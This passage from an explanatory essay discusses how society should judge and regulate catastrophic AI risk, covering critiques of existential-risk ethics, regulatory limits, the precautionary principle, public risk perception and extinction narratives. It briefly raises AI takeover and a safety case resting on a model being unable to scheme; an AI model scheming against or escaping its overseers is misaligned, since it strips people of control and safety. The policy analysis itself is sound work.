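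These values affect which outcomes count as catastrophes. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, extinction in a nuclear war and a fair, sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category.

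They also worry that governments could use the argument to justify mass surveillance or emergency powers, because almost any sacrifice in the present seems justified if the future holds 10⁵⁴ lives. They think researchers should study the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, and that citizens' assemblies should judge which risks are worth taking.

Supporters of the dominant approach can answer some of this by pointing out that even people who ignore future generations have reason to care about extinction. A yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, the superforecasters' figure, amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, because they think extinction would be bad under most moral theories. The two sides disagree about how much people should give up to prevent it and whether slow technological progress is also a disaster.

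Supporters also say that the case for acting on AI does not depend on tiny probabilities. Cremer and Kemp reply that this argument works only for AI, and only if the estimates can be trusted. The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to leave the question of values open by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that people need some idea of a good future before they can say what threatens it. For instance, some people might see a long halt to AI development as safety, while others might see it as the loss of a good future.

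One of their criticisms, that researchers rarely ask how to stop dangerous technologies, is now dated because many people worried about AI have called for a pause since 2023.

### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI. Britain's experience suggests how a regulator might combine expert estimates with public judgement. The Health and Safety Executive revised its account of tolerable risk from nuclear power stations after inviting public comment. The government has sometimes followed public opinion over the risk figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, it asked for views on licensing companies that run such activities. Deaths had been rare, and Britain normally reserves licensing for much more dangerous work, but the public wanted it, and the rules came into force in 1996.

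This meets much of Cremer and Kemp's demand, since the values are stated openly and the public has a say in them. Such an arrangement is harder to make for AI. The people of Canvey Island could at least complain to their own government, but a model released in California may endanger people in countries that had no part in the decision. Future generations cannot take part at all. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies of citizens from around the world, but no such assembly has authority over an AI company.

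Public participation could also produce a stricter limit than many experts would choose. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They see this caution as a useful check on people who would take enormous risks for the sake of a theory. Caution can also do harm, for example if a country that rejects nuclear power burns more coal instead.

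### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, as Mandel describes it, governments should require steps to reduce a potentially serious threat even when scientists do not fully understand it. The principle suits AI takeover well in some ways, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability and the harm might be permanent. Nobody could reverse an extinction, but a government that delays AI can lift the restrictions if it later finds the danger exaggerated.

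The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that, taken strictly, it forbids everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so the principle rules them out too. Mandel applies the objection to AI, arguing that a very cautious civilisation might fail to develop the technology it needs to survive some other threat.

An invented example shows why caution alone cannot settle this. Suppose delaying powerful AI by ten years would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 3%, but that the AI would have protected humanity from other causes of extinction during those years. If the other causes add up to a 0.1% risk a year, the delay removes two percentage points of risk but adds one. At 0.3% a year, it adds three. Judging whether the delay is the cautious choice therefore requires estimates of these risks, which the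 precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

HSE avoids some of this difficulty by using a narrower form of precaution, which supports outright bans in a few cases where nobody can be confident that any control measure would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical, in 1967 because workers' exposure was so hard to control. Such a rule forbids very little and doesn't need a precise probability of harm. Applied to AI, it would require developers to show that they can control a system before they build it. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not be enough for a more capable model, because the case relied on Gemini being unable to scheme successfully. The rule would still do harm if it kept a safe and useful system off the market, so a government would have to decide how much confidence to demand.

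### Why some dangers alarm people more than others

People do not judge dangers by expected deaths alone. Around 1980, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it 20th.

Slovic's later work traced much of this gap to two sets of qualities. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, that could kill many at once, or that others impose on them. They are also uneasy about hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Slovic did not regard these reactions as simple mistakes. It is reasonable to object more to a risk imposed by a company than to one a person has chosen, and HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

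Mandel's review found that the public was not much more alarmed than the experts, even though AI catastrophe has nearly all of these qualities. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, slightly below the AI experts' 3%. Officials often tried to reassure the public about nuclear power by pointing to the experts' lower estimates, but they cannot do that with AI.

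The agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. College graduates are not the whole public, and someone who answers "2%" may only mean that extinction is unlikely but possible. Mandel says the reasons for the agreement remain obscure. Both groups may also have been reacting to the same news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of an AI catastrophe, assuming one happens this century, moved from 2050 to 2038 in the nine months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This change could reflect real evidence of faster progress or the sudden attention to AI.

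Metaculus forecasters also estimated what would cause a global catastrophe if one happened. In July 2023 they gave AI a 41% chance, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5%, and nanotechnology 3%. The total is 109%, which may be because a catastrophe can have more than one cause and different people answered each question, but it also suggests that such figures are imprecise.

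### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the AI safety community often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or benefits, then asked how worried they were about each kind of risk.

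Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

It is weaker evidence about governments and funders. A person can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. Warnings about extinction could therefore draw money and legislation away from everyday harms without changing public opinion. They could also have the opposite effect, if alarm persuades a government to set up a regulator that then deals with everyday harms as well. Researchers would have to study budgets and legislation to find out which has happened.
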